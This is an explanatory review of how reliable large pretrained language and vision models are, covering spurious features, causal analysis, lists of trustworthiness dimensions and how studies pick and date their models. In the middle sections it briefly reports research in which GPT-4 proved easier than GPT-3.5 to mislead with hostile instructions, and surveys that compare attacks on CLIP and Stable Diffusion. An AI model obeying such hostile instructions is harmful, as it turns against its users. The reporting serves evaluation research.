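# How reliable are large pretrained language and vision models? Robustness, fairness and causality

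## What are large pretrained models, and what makes one reliable?

A large pretrained model is a neural network that a developer trains once on a very broad collection of text or images, and that the developer or others then adapt to many tasks. In 2021, researchers at Stanford also named these "foundation models". ChatGPT runs on one, as do image generators and many systems that search or label pictures. Because thousands of products can use the same model, a fault from the initial training can appear in all of them. This is a large part of why researchers study how reliable these models are, and not only how often they are right.

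### Pretraining and adaptation

Most text models learn by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) in existing text. Developers seldom publish the details of this training, but *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) does so for six open language models. Four of the six trained on the same 22 trillion tokens. The largest, with about 375 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), trained on 15.1 trillion. The data includes a large share of web text, along with code, mathematics, scientific writing and material in 17 languages. About 10 trillion of the tokens are synthetic, meaning that software generated them rather than people.

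Pretraining produces a base model, which *Controllable AI* (2026) describes as fluent and broadly knowledgeable but not yet adapted to any task. One way to adapt it is fine-tuning, in which a developer continues the training on a much smaller and more specific dataset. *Towards Trustworthy and Aligned Machine Learning* (Liu, Chaudhary and Wang, 2023) notes that developers usually fine-tune in small steps and for a short time, so that the parameters stay close to their pretrained values. A variant that uses fewer computing resources freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones. Prompting normally leaves the parameters unchanged and adapts the model through its input, where the user writes an instruction, perhaps with a few worked examples.

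In training on human feedback, annotators rank several answers to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give the preferred answers higher scores. The developer then adjusts the language model to produce answers that score well, with a penalty for changing too much. For mathematics and code, an automatic check can replace the annotators, a method that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Developers combine these stages freely. The K2 Team, for example, trained five separate experts from its largest model by reinforcement learning, merged them into one, and fine-tuned the result. A finding about a base model may therefore not hold for the chatbot built from it.

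### The kinds of model

Text models, such as the GPT and Llama families, take in text and return text. An image encoder turns a picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that other programs can use. *DINOv2* (2023) introduced a series of encoders pretrained on curated, unlabeled images. Their embeddings are good enough that a very simple classifier can work from them. *DINOv3* (2025) is the successor.

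Segmentation models mark which pixels belong to an object. The best known is the Segment Anything Model (SAM). *Prompt Engineering in Segment Anything Model* (2025) explains that one part of SAM encodes the image, another encodes the user's prompt (a point or a box), and a small decoder combines the two to outline the object. SAM 2 extended this to video, but *The SAM2-to-SAM3 Gap in the Segment Anything Model Family* (2025) notes that it still needed points, boxes or rough masks. The current version, described in *SAM 3* (2025), also accepts words as prompts, but not complex text queries.

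CLIP matches images to text. It has one encoder for each, and training moves a picture's embedding closer to that of its own caption and further from those of other pictures' captions. To classify a photograph, a user writes candidate captions, such as "a photo of a tortoise", and picks the one whose embedding is closest to the photograph's. CLIP is a vision-language model, meaning that it handles images and text together. Other vision-language models generate text, and developers usually build them around a language model. The recipe in *LoopVL* (2026), for example, starts with a pretrained language model, attaches a visual interface, trains on images and text together, and finishes with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Image generators such as DALL-E, Stable Diffusion and Midjourney produce pictures from written descriptions.

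### What the training rewards

Much of this training comes down to one formula. Take $n$ training examples, each an input $x_i$ with a correct output $y_i$, and a model $f$ with parameters $\theta$. A loss function $\ell$ measures how bad each output is, and training looks for the parameters with the lowest average:

$$\underset{\theta}{\arg\min}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i;\theta),\,y_i\big)$$

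For a text model, $x$ is the text so far ($x_{<t}$) and $y$ is the next token ($x_t$). The loss is $-\log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$, which is small when the model gave the actual next token a high probability. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) writes this objective as a sum of log-probabilities to maximise, and uses the same form for supervised fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues show that parameter-efficient fine-tuning and trained prompts also minimise an average loss, and differ only in which parameters are trained.

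A model can lower the average in the formula by using any feature of the input that helps predict $y$, even if that feature has nothing to do with why $y$ is correct.

Liu and colleagues use sea turtles and tortoises to illustrate the problem. People photograph sea turtles mostly in the sea and tortoises in many different places, so the background correlates with the label. A model trained on these photographs may well use the water to tell the animals apart, rather than the feet or shell, as a marine biologist would.

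Some invented numbers show why a model might rely on the background. Suppose the training set has 1,000 photographs of sea turtles, 950 in the sea and 50 on land, and 1,000 of tortoises, 950 on land and 50 with the sea behind them. The rule "sea means sea turtle" then scores 95%. Suppose also that a rule based on shell and flippers scores 92%, because the animal's shape is hard to make out in some pictures, and that the two rules' errors are independent. The loss in the table is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability given to the right animal.

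| Rule (illustrative numbers) | Average loss in training | Accuracy in training | Accuracy when background is unrelated to animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background only | 0.20 | 95% | 50% |
| Shape only | 0.28 | 92% | 92% |
| Both, weighted to fit the training photographs | 0.11 | 95% | 50% |

A biologist would want the shape rule, but it has the worst training loss of the three. The rule in the third row is more troubling because a flexible model will tend towards it. It uses both shape and background, but when the two disagree in the training photographs, the background is right about 62% of the time, so the rule sides with the background. Its accuracy therefore drops along with the background rule's when the backgrounds change. If the new photographs reverse the pattern, with most sea turtles on beaches and most tortoises by the water, the accuracy of both rules falls to 5%.

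The background here is a spurious feature, meaning that it is correlated with the right answer in the training data but does not determine it. A decision rule that relies on a spurious feature is called a shortcut. The change from the first set of photographs to the second is a distribution shift, which is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Test data of a kind not found in the training data are called out-of-distribution.

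The ranking in the table would change if the collection included photographs of sea turtles on beaches, but not if it only gained more photographs from the same source. Web-scale collections contain plenty of beach photographs like these, and this variety is the main reason to hope that the problem affects large pretrained models less than small ones. But a background, phrase or demographic detail that goes with the answer across the whole web remains a useful predictor however much of the web a developer collects.

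Whether a feature counts as spurious also depends on what the model is for. Liu and colleagues put "causal" and "spurious" in quotation marks for this reason. If an app will only sort pictures from the same sources as the training set, the water is a good clue.

### Three levels of question

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), the computer scientist Judea Pearl divides questions about cause and effect into three levels. All three apply to the turtle photographs. Here, $B$ is the background and $\hat{Y}$ is the model's answer.

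Association describes which things occur together, such as how often the model answers "sea turtle" when the background is sea, $P(\hat{Y}=\text{turtle}\mid B=\text{sea})$. One could find this probability by counting, but a high value would be weak evidence that the model relies on the background. A biologist who ignored the water entirely would say "sea turtle" for 95% of those pictures, because 95% of them show sea turtles.

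To intervene on the background, a researcher pastes every animal onto sand, leaves the animals as they are, and counts the answers again. This gives $P(\hat{Y}=\text{turtle}\mid do(B=\text{sand}))$, where $do$ means that the background was set rather than selected. If the researcher instead selected the existing photographs taken on land, 95% of them would show tortoises, so animal and background would change together. After the edit, half the animals are still sea turtles. The background rule now never outputs "sea turtle", while the shape rule outputs it as often as before. Liu and colleagues suggest a similar test for a model that may be relying on the blue of the ocean, which is to turn all the images grey and see how the predictions change.

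A counterfactual question concerns one case that has already happened. For example, if a model labelled a photograph of a turtle at sea "sea turtle", we can ask what it would have answered had the same turtle been on sand. The probability that it would have given the same answer is $P(\hat{Y}_{B=\text{sand}}=\text{turtle}\mid B=\text{sea},\hat{Y}=\text{turtle})$. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) distinguishes interventions from counterfactuals by time, with interventions typically looking forward and counterfactuals looking back. *Diffusion Causal Models for Counterfactual Estimation* (2022) defines a counterfactual as an intervention on a given instance. Interventional and counterfactual analyses can lead to different conclusions. If changing the background to sand turned 100 answers from "sea turtle" to "tortoise" and another 100 the opposite way, the overall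 share of each answer would stay the same, even though the background had changed the answer in 200 cases.

Pearl argues that data from a lower level cannot answer a question from a higher one, however large the dataset. This is a serious obstacle in medicine, because researchers cannot go back and observe the same patients without the drug they received. Models are easier to study because a researcher can run the same model on both the original photograph and the edited one. However, a real turtle on sand would lie in different light and hold its flippers differently, so replacing only the background pixels doesn't fully show how the model would have responded if the turtle had been on sand.

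Pearl also holds that robustness to a changed environment "requires a causal model of the environment". The turtle table partly supports this, since the training photographs don't show which of the two clues will still work in a new setting. That knowledge has to come from somewhere, but not necessarily from the model. Liu and colleagues show that randomising the backgrounds in the training set has the same effect as an intervention, and that a model trained in the ordinary way on the randomised set no longer learns the link with the background.

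All of this concerns what causes a model's own answers. Answering questions about causes in the world, such as whether aspirin will cure a headache, is a separate problem, and success at one does not imply success at the other.

### Reliability is more than average accuracy

Two models can both be right 90% of the time and deserve very different amounts of trust. One might be right for 90% of users in every group, while the other is right for 95% of a group that makes up four fifths of users but only 70% of the remaining fifth. Models with the same accuracy can also differ in how predictable their errors are. If a model always fails on the same tenth of questions, users can learn to avoid those questions. If it fails on any question one time in ten, at random, users can't predict its errors, and the chance that it answers a given question correctly five times in a row is only 59%.

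Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) built measurements around this distinction in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid 2026, as agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser. The tasks were 165 general-assistant problems and 26 customer-service cases. Each model attempted every task five times under identical conditions. The researchers also reworded each instruction in five ways, injected faults such as failed tool calls, and changed the format of the data the tools returned. They scored consistency on a task as $(2p-1)^2$, where $p$ is the share of attempts that succeed, so a model that always succeeds or always fails gets 1 and one that succeeds half the time gets 0. Over two years of releases, accuracy climbed but overall reliability improved only slightly.

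Their study covers two sets of tasks and a single agent design for each, so the exact scores may not carry over to other settings. But the distinction between accuracy and reliability does not depend on those scores, and other researchers draw it too. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) borrows from psychological testing to distinguish stability across repeated runs of the same prompt from stability when irrelevant details of the prompt change. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds a comparison of a system's stated confidence with its record. Researchers disagree about the full list of dimensions, meaning the properties to judge a model on apart from its average accuracy.

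Robustness is on nearly every list, but *A.I. Robustness* (2022), a survey, found the notion "ill-defined", with some researchers studying tiny alterations designed to fool a model and others studying changes that arise naturally. *Algorithmic Robustness* (2023) treats a system as robust to the extent that its performance holds steady when some aspect of the task or environment changes. Liu and colleagues conclude that a study "must specify what the model is robust against". For example, the shape rule for turtles is fully robust to new backgrounds but would do badly on photographs that hide the flippers. Rabanser and colleagues found the same unevenness in real systems. Most of the models they tested coped well with broken tools and altered data formats, but many did worse when the researchers only reworded the instructions.

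Once the change is specified, Rabanser and colleagues divide accuracy after it by accuracy before it and cap the result at 1. In the invented turtle example, after the switch to unrelated backgrounds, the background rule scores 50/95, or about 0.53, and the shape rule scores 1. A coin toss would also score 1, since it is right half the time before and after the change, so the ratio means little without the accuracy figures.

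## Which dimensions of reliability do researchers list, and does causality belong?

Researchers have proposed many lists of the properties that make a pretrained model reliable or, more commonly, "trustworthy". *Mapping Trustworthiness in Large Language Models* (2025), a study of the literature, compiles 18 definitions of trust or trustworthiness and reports no clear consensus. Most lists include robustness and fairness, but hardly any include causality, although some researchers think it explains how the other properties are connected.

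### Where the lists come from

Some authors start from reliability engineering, the study of risk and fault tolerance in machines. Tran, Liu and colleagues (2022) borrowed the word "reliability" from it in *Plex*. They call a model reliable if it estimates its own uncertainty well, performs well on new kinds of data, and adapts from few examples. They tested this with 10 types of task on 40 datasets of images and text. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* draws on the same discipline but also covers agents. It lists the four headings that Rabanser and colleagues use for agents (consistency, robustness, predictability and safety), plus recoverability and governability. Neither list has a heading for fairness, perhaps because engineers developed these ideas for machines that don't make decisions about people.

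Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), went through the calls for papers of the main AI conferences and listed 32 properties that these research communities study. They kept the seven that anyone can measure from a model's inputs and outputs, without knowing how the developer built the model or where people will use it. This excluded privacy. It also excluded reliability itself, because they held that measuring reliability requires knowledge of the wider system.

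*DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) focused more on security, testing GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with both ordinary prompts and prompts written to make the models misbehave. GPT-4 usually did better on standard tests but was easier to mislead with hostile instructions, possibly because it followed instructions more precisely. A study without hostile prompts would have ranked GPT-4 ahead.

Other lists start from ethics and social norms. *Trustworthy LLMs* (Yang Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) is about whether a model's outputs agree with social norms, values and regulations. It has seven categories, which the MIT AI Risk Repository (2026) divides into 29 subcategories. *TrustLLM* (2024) proposes eight dimensions but includes tests for only six, because transparency and accountability are hard to benchmark. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) examines language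 models on the same six.

Liu and colleagues look for failures that come from misleading patterns in the training data. They leave out privacy because it doesn't fit that approach well. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2025) surveys language, image and video models together. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) is meant for regulators as well as developers, so it includes governance and human oversight.

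| List | Dimensions | Place of causality |
|---|---|---|
| Tran and colleagues, 2022 | Uncertainty, robust generalization, adaptation | Not listed; spurious features appear as a robustness problem |
| Liang and colleagues, 2022 | Accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity, efficiency | Among the 32 candidates, but not among the seven |
| Wang and colleagues, 2023 | Toxicity, stereotype bias, adversarial robustness, out-of-distribution robustness, robustness to adversarial demonstrations, privacy, machine ethics, fairness | Not listed; a test of spurious correlations comes under robustness |
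| Liu and colleagues, 2023 | Robustness, adversarial robustness, interpretability, fairness | Not a dimension, but the framework that connects all four |
| *Trustworthy LLMs*, 2023 | Reliability, safety, fairness, resistance to misuse, explainability and reasoning, social norms, robustness | Not a main category; questions about causes would fit under reasoning |
| *TrustLLM*, 2024 | Truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy, machine ethics, transparency, accountability | Not listed |
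| Yang and colleagues, 2025 | Bias and fairness, security and privacy, uncertainty, explainability, distribution shift | Not listed |
| *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models*, 2025 | Truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy, machine ethics (for language models) | Not listed |
| Raza and colleagues, 2026 | Capability, robustness, safety, fairness, transparency, governance, oversight, efficiency | Not listed |
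| *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, 2026 | Consistency, robustness, predictability, safety, recoverability, governability | Not listed |

### What each heading covers

The same word can mean different things on different lists. Reliability is the whole subject for Tran and colleagues, one of seven categories in *Trustworthy LLMs*, and a part of robustness for Raza and colleagues. Most authors make robustness a part of trustworthiness, but *A Survey on Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2023) puts the two side by side. Raza and colleagues count only non-hostile changes as tests of robustness and put attacks under safety, while two of Wang and colleagues' three kinds of robustness involve attacks. A model that gets better at withstanding text crafted to fool it therefore gains in robustness on Wang and colleagues' list and in safety on Raza and colleagues' list.

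The placement of calibration varies even more. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, of 1,000 sentences that it rates as 70% likely to be toxic, about 700 should be toxic. Liang and colleagues give calibration its own heading, Tran and colleagues treat it as part of uncertainty, and Raza and colleagues put trustworthy confidence under transparency. *Trustworthy LLMs* includes calibration in reliability, which it defines as "generating correct, truthful and consistent output with proper confidence", as quoted in *Determinants of LLM-assisted Decision-Making* (2024).

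*DecodingTrust* and *TrustLLM* list privacy as a separate dimension, while Raza and colleagues and *Trustworthy LLMs* include it in safety. *TrustLLM* places hallucination, which means stating false things fluently, under truthfulness. Yang and colleagues discuss it as a limitation of the models, separately from their main issues. HELM has no heading for hallucination, but one of its question sets, TruthfulQA, tests whether models give true answers, and the result counts towards accuracy.

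Some of this variation comes from the kind of system each author had in mind. In most *Plex* tasks, the model chooses from fixed labels, so it can be wrong but can't invent a court ruling or insult anyone. Liang and colleagues measured 98 of 112 combinations of task and metric. Most of the others were meaningless, such as toxicity in a task where the model generates no text.

Agents can do damage before anyone reads their output. Raza and colleagues give an agent the lowest mark for safety if its rate of unsafe actions reaches 20%, however well it does on the other safety tests. They also mark a dimension "not applicable" when no test exists for a type of system, so that a missing test doesn't look like a failure.

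### One edit can test two dimensions

Suppose a company uses a chatbot to rate job applications, and a researcher changes an applicant's name from Greg to Brad. Both names suggest a white man, so a changed rating is a failure of robustness. If the researcher instead changes Greg to Jamal, the new name suggests a different ethnic group, so the edit becomes a test of fairness.

In HELM, Liang and colleagues tested robustness by adding misspellings and changing capital letters. They tested fairness by replacing words that signal gender or race, or by rewriting the text from Standard American English into African American English. In both cases they took the worst result across the versions of each question.

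Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is the Solution*, give a general account of this overlap. They describe each dimension as a demand for invariance, meaning that the model's behaviour should stay the same under certain changes. In its simplest form, for a model $f$, an input $x$ and a set $T$ of changes that should not matter, the demand is

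$$f(t(x)) = f(x)\quad\text{for every } t \in T.$$

For fairness, $T$ contains changes to a person's group, and for robustness it contains changes of setting or source. Privacy concerns a change to the training data, where removing any one person's records should produce much the same model. Explainability is more demanding, because the output should stay the same under irrelevant changes and respond understandably to relevant ones.

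Comparing the tests also helps to interpret their results. If changing Greg to Jamal alters the rating in 5% of applications, and changing Greg to Brad alters it in 4%, most of the effect may be general instability rather than discrimination. The direction of the changes would help to distinguish the two, since random instability should raise about as many ratings as it lowers, while discrimination should mostly lower them.

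Some failures involve both robustness and fairness. In an earlier paper, *Causality Is Key to Understand and Balance Multiple Goals in Trustworthy ML* (2025), Binkyte and colleagues use the link between "doctor" and "male" as an example of poor robustness, though most readers would probably call it unfair. Robustness can also differ between groups. In HELM, a model called OPT correctly judged whether online comments were toxic 51.3% of the time for comments that mentioned Black people and 50.8% for those that mentioned white people. With misspellings and similar changes, these figures fell to 8.8% and 24.3%. OPT was barely better than chance before the changes, so this is poor evidence about capable models, but it shows that similar accuracy can hide unequal robustness.

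### HELM's correlations

Liang and colleagues compared 30 language models, all now long out of date, on 16 core tasks. More accurate models also tended to be more robust and fairer, and the correlations were very strong. At the time, this suggested that developers could improve all three together.

But the way HELM measures robustness and fairness makes a strong correlation with accuracy likely, because both scores are accuracies taken after a change to the text. If five imaginary models answered 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90% of questions correctly, and misspellings lowered those scores by 5, 10, 5, 10 and 5 points, the correlation between accuracy before and after the misspellings would be 0.99. The correlation between original accuracy and points lost would be zero, so a model's accuracy would not predict how much it lost. In HELM's question-answering tasks, losses were mostly between 5 and 10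 points, while the models' accuracies differed by much more.

Liang and colleagues thought their result depended partly on their choice of measures. They found the link with fairness surprising, since several earlier studies had found a trade-off between fairness and accuracy. They didn't think their result contradicted those studies, which measured fairness differently and didn't prompt language models with a few examples.

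There were also large exceptions. On NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, the third most accurate model's score fell from 72.6% to 38.9% when the researchers altered the text. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the best ending for a passage, one model was about a point more accurate than another but nearly two points less accurate after the fairness changes.

HELM's other metrics didn't follow the pattern. Models with better fairness scores tended to mention men and women less evenly in the text they wrote, which HELM counts separately as bias. More accurate models were better calibrated on OpenBookQA but worse calibrated on HellaSwag, even though both are sets of common-sense questions. So even in 2022 there was little support for replacing the separate dimensions with one overall score.

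### What causality could add

Liu and colleagues argue that researchers on robustness, interpretability and fairness have often invented the same methods independently. One of these methods adds a penalty to the ordinary training formula:

$$\underset{\theta}{\arg\min}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\ell\big(f(x_i;\theta),\,y_i\big)-\lambda\,\ell\big(h(f_k(x_i;\theta);\phi),\,d_i\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the usual loss. In the second, $f_k$ is the output of the model's $k$-th layer, and $h$ is a small side network that predicts $d_i$ from it. Here $d_i$ is something the model should ignore, such as whether an image is a photograph or a sketch. Training pushes the side network to predict $d_i$ correctly and the main model to make that prediction fail, with $\lambda$ setting the weight of the second term. When $d_i$ is the kind of image, the method is meant to help a model handle new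 kinds. The same formula gives a method for fairness if $d_i$ is a person's ethnic group.

The formula doesn't specify what belongs in $d_i$, and a poor choice harms the model. In the turtle example, the background went with the animal in 95% of the training photographs. If the model's internal representation identifies the animal perfectly, the side network can predict the background correctly 95% of the time from the animal alone. The representation can't lose all information about the background without also losing information about the animal. The penalty applies whether the representation reveals the background because the model used the water or because it used the flippers.

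Binkyte and colleagues think causality is needed when dimensions conflict. In their 2026 paper, they argue that these conflicts arise because developers require a model's answer to stay the same whenever a feature changes, instead of blocking only the routes by which that feature shouldn't affect the answer. For example, changing "he" to "she" in a request for a recommendation letter shouldn't change how strongly the letter recommends the person, but changing a patient's sex in a medical question may rightly change the answer, because some disease risks differ between the sexes.

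They illustrate this with synthetic hospital data, from which a model has to predict whether a patient will be readmitted within 30 days. Age affects readmission partly through the patient's health, which shows in laboratory results, and they accept this route as legitimate. Age is also linked to insurance type, which they treat as an unfair stand-in for age. Each hospital's records also contain quirks that help predict readmission at that hospital but don't reflect the patient's health.

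An ordinary fairness penalty on age weakened the legitimate effect of age along with the unfair one. Accuracy dropped substantially, and the model did no better at a hospital it hadn't seen. Adding random noise to every feature to protect privacy also reduced accuracy, and an attacker could still infer a patient's insurance type from the other features. The best method for fairness, privacy and explainability gave the model a causal graph, a diagram of which variables affect which others, and used it to drop the variables that shouldn't count.

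Much of this success follows from how the authors measured it. They measured fairness by how little the predictions depended on insurance type, and explainability by how much of the prediction came from approved features. A model given only the approved features gets the highest score on both. The graph was also guaranteed to be correct, because the authors generated the data from it. The result for the unseen hospital is more informative. There, a method with only partial causal knowledge, trained on data from several hospitals, beat the one with the full graph.

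### Why most lists leave it out

Liang and colleagues dropped causality because they thought measuring it requires knowing how the developer made the model. This is only partly true. Explaining why a model came to rely on the background of a photograph probably does require knowing about its training, but an edited photograph is enough to show whether the model relies on the background.

HELM includes a similar test under robustness, using yes-or-no questions that people had edited so that the right answer changed. GPT-J was right on 55% of the original questions, but its worst-case accuracy over the edited versions was 3.6%. A program that always answered "yes" would show much the same pattern. Wang and colleagues also put a causal test under robustness. They gave models worked examples in which an irrelevant feature was correlated with the answer, and GPT-3.5 was more easily misled than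 GPT-4.

A more serious difficulty is that nobody has a causal graph for an arbitrary photograph or paragraph. Binkyte and colleagues accept that an incorrect graph can make a model ignore the wrong features. Without a graph, a developer can train on data from many settings and hope that only the dependable features stay predictive in all of them. But Binkyte and colleagues write that if all the settings share a bias, the model may learn correlations that are "spurious but stable". This is a particular worry for models trained on the web, where a stereotype can appear in almost every source.

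Causal knowledge also isn't enough to determine what is fair. Age may affect the chance of readmission, but a hospital might still have good reasons not to use it. In the synthetic example, the authors had to choose which routes were acceptable because they couldn't have learned this from the data. Liu and colleagues similarly say that the features a fair model should use need not be causal. They conclude that studying trustworthiness requires first learning what the people affected want from the model.

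There is also an argument that a separate causality score would be redundant. Binkyte and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Richens and Everitt, which shows that an agent able to cope with a wide enough range of environments must have learned a causal model of them. If so, a thorough test of robustness would already cover causality. But real robustness tests cover only the changes that someone thought to try, whereas a researcher who knows that a model recognizes turtles by the water around them can predict mistakes on beach photos before anyone tests them. This seems a good reason to run causal tests, but a weak one for adding a causality score to the list, because the tests mostly explain failures of robustness and fairness.

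Answering questions about cause and effect is an ability, like arithmetic or translation, and fits more naturally under reasoning than under reliability. It may still affect the other dimensions. Binkyte and colleagues point to research in which language models help to draw causal graphs from what they have learned of the scientific literature. If developers rely on such graphs to decide what other models should ignore, mistakes in causal reasoning could make those models less robust and less fair.

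## How do surveys choose their models, and how does that shape the findings?

Nobody can test every pretrained model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined a Hugging Face leaderboard that hosted more than 2,000 language models. Any claim about the reliability of "large pretrained models" therefore rests on a sample, and researchers often say little about how they picked it.

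For text, Liu and colleagues list the GPT family, Google's BERT and PaLM, and Meta's LLaMA. For images, they list DINOv2 and the segmentation models SAM and SEEM. For images and text together, they list CLIP, DALL-E, Flamingo, BLIP and GPT-4. They say they chose these models because they had become prominent well beyond machine learning and because the survey concentrates on vision and language. That focus probably explains why they praise AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, but leave it off the list.

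The survey doesn't give versions or sizes, say which models anyone can download, or explain what would rule a model out. "The GPT family" alone runs from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The list is also a poor guide to the evidence, because the survey's account of failures names only GPT models, BERT and SAM from it. The account also names ELMo (an older text model) and Stable Diffusion, which aren't on the list. A reader could easily assume that someone had found the same faults in other listed models, such as PaLM or DINOv2.

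### Inherited samples and chosen ones

Theirs is a literature survey, which inherits its models from the papers it reviews. A benchmark study picks its own models and tests them.

Surveys inherit their models from the papers they review, so the models a survey discusses can differ from the models behind its findings. *Trustworthy Large Models in Vision* (Guo, Xu and Liu, 2023) introduces the field with its "most influential" models and describes GPT-4V and LLaVA-1.5, both new at the time, as predominant. But of the nine attacks it compares in detail, four target CLIP or an open version of it, three target Stable Diffusion, one targets DALL-E 2 and one targets a small captioning model. *A Survey on Evaluation of Large Language Models* similarly relies largely on tests of ChatGPT to conclude that language models are good at sentiment analysis.

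Wang and colleagues' benchmark study concentrated on two models, while TrustLLM covered 16, according to the review *Towards Trustworthy AI* (2024). *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* also includes its own tests of language models.

*A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Si, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 27 papers on ways to make a model more trustworthy without further training, and counts how many used each model. The 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 appeared in ten papers, the 13-billion version in eight, GPT-3.5 in four and GPT-4 in two. About half the papers tested nothing above 12 billion parameters. For their own tests, Si and colleagues chose three Llama models and one Mistral model, partly "to align with prior work". This makes their results easier to compare with earlier ones, but it also repeats the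 earlier papers' heavy use of Llama.

### What researchers go by

Researchers often choose a model because it is prominent, but access can matter more. They can add instructions to a prompt without having the model's weights (its parameters), but they need the weights to change its internal activations. *Do You Trust Me?* (2026), which looks for trust-related signals inside language models, uses three small models with public weights. When a developer keeps the weights private, researchers usually pay to send prompts through a programming interface, as Wang and colleagues did.

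Cost can also affect which model researchers use. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) planned to have GPT-5.4 mini read the papers for *Frontier Lag*, their audit of AI evaluations, but switched to a DeepSeek model partly because it cost about 7% as much per token.

Other surveys choose models to suit their research question. Si and colleagues wanted models ranging from 7 to 70 billion parameters. Rabanser and colleagues measured change over time, so they needed models from different years. Kim and colleagues wanted as many models as possible, so they took most of their data from two leaderboards that already had the models' answers.

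| Study | Models | Open or closed weights | Recent models included | Basis of the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, 2023 | 12 names or families, across text and images | Both | GPT-4, SAM | Prominence; focus on vision and language |
| *A Survey on Evaluation of Large Language Models*, 2023 | Those in the papers reviewed, often ChatGPT | Both | GPT-4 | Inherited |
| Guo and colleagues, 2023 | Mainly CLIP and Stable Diffusion in the comparison of attacks | Mostly open | GPT-4V, LLaVA-1.5 (introduction only) | Influence; otherwise inherited |
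| Wang and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with others in an appendix | Closed; open in the appendix | GPT-4, about three months old | Proposed use in health care and finance |
| *TrustLLM*, 2024 | 16 language models | Both | Llama 2 | Comparison across open and closed models |
| Kim and colleagues, 2025 | 349, 71 and 20 language models in three datasets | 349 open; both kinds in the others | Llama 3.2 | Mostly answers already on leaderboards |
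| *Do You Trust Me?*, 2026 | One each from Llama, Qwen and Mistral | Open | Qwen 2.5, over a year old | Access to internal activations |
| Si and colleagues, 2026 | Three Llama models and one Mistral | Open | Llama 3.1, over a year old | Earlier papers; range of sizes |

### Results that are old when they appear

*When Technology Outruns Science* (Gabashvili, 2026) examined 1,845 publications that compared or tested language models. The newest model in each was typically 474 days old at publication. Of the publications from 2026 whose newest model had a successor Gabashvili could identify, 97% came out after that successor.

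Slow peer review explains only part of the delay. Preprints, which skip peer review, used newer models, with a median age of 218 days. But of the journal articles published after a successor to their model was released, 80.6% were already out of date when the journal received them. Most of the delay seems to build up while researchers choose models, run tests and write.

Researchers move on to newer models, but too slowly to stop the lag from growing. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) put the average lag in medical studies at about six quarters by mid-2026. It would have been nearly eleven if researchers had kept to the 2023 mix of model families.

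Age in days doesn't show how much weaker an older model is, so Gringras and Salahshoor used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score and sets GPT-5 at 150. Across 12,668 papers, the best model in the typical study scored 10.45 points below the best one available at the time of testing, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap between the best tested and best available models was growing by about four points a year.

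The exact size of the gap is uncertain because most papers don't state when they ran their tests. Gringras and Salahshoor assumed the tests took place 180 days before publication. In the 746 papers that did give a date and could be scored, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Teams that record the date may be more careful about choosing a current model, so this figure could be too low for the other papers.

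An old result can still be right. Gringras and Salahshoor found no clear difference in how far behind the frontier the models were in papers with negative and positive conclusions, though they had expected the negative papers to use models further behind. Results on reliability may also go out of date more slowly than results on accuracy, since Rabanser and colleagues saw reliability improve much less than accuracy over two years of releases. But only testing a newer model can show whether a particular weakness remains.

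### When one family stands for all

The main model came from the GPT, Claude, Gemini or Llama family in 86.7% of the papers that Gringras and Salahshoor could match to a known model.

The main comparison by Wang and colleagues is narrower still, because OpenAI made both models. GPT-4's weakness to hostile prompts could have come from following instructions precisely, in which case capable models from other companies should share it, or from something particular to OpenAI's training. Two OpenAI models aren't enough to tell which. The appendix adds several open models, including LLaMA and Alpaca, but Alpaca is a fine-tuned LLaMA.

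Findings from a larger sample can still depend on one model. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, tested whether 24 models tended to get the same groups of questions right or wrong, as they might if they lacked the same knowledge. Apart from differences in overall skill, the largest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters. This pattern depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, and only a weaker pattern remained when that model was removed.

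### When one name covers several models

A developer can change a closed model without changing the name that users see. Wang and colleagues therefore used fixed versions, gpt-4-0314 and gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, because the models "continue to evolve over time". Someone who tested "GPT-4" a year later might have got different answers without being able to tell whether the model or the test caused the difference. Researchers can avoid this problem by using a fixed version, but only while the developer keeps it available.

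"ChatGPT" is a worse label because the product has run on several models. In one earlier review that Gabashvili used, 210 of 761 records gave no version of ChatGPT. Gringras and Salahshoor treated "ChatGPT" without a version as GPT-3.5 Turbo. When they instead guessed the version from the date and any mention of a paid subscription, their median gap fell from 10.45 to 9.01 points. The overall finding still held, but the label helped little in interpreting any single paper.

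### Small open models in place of the frontier

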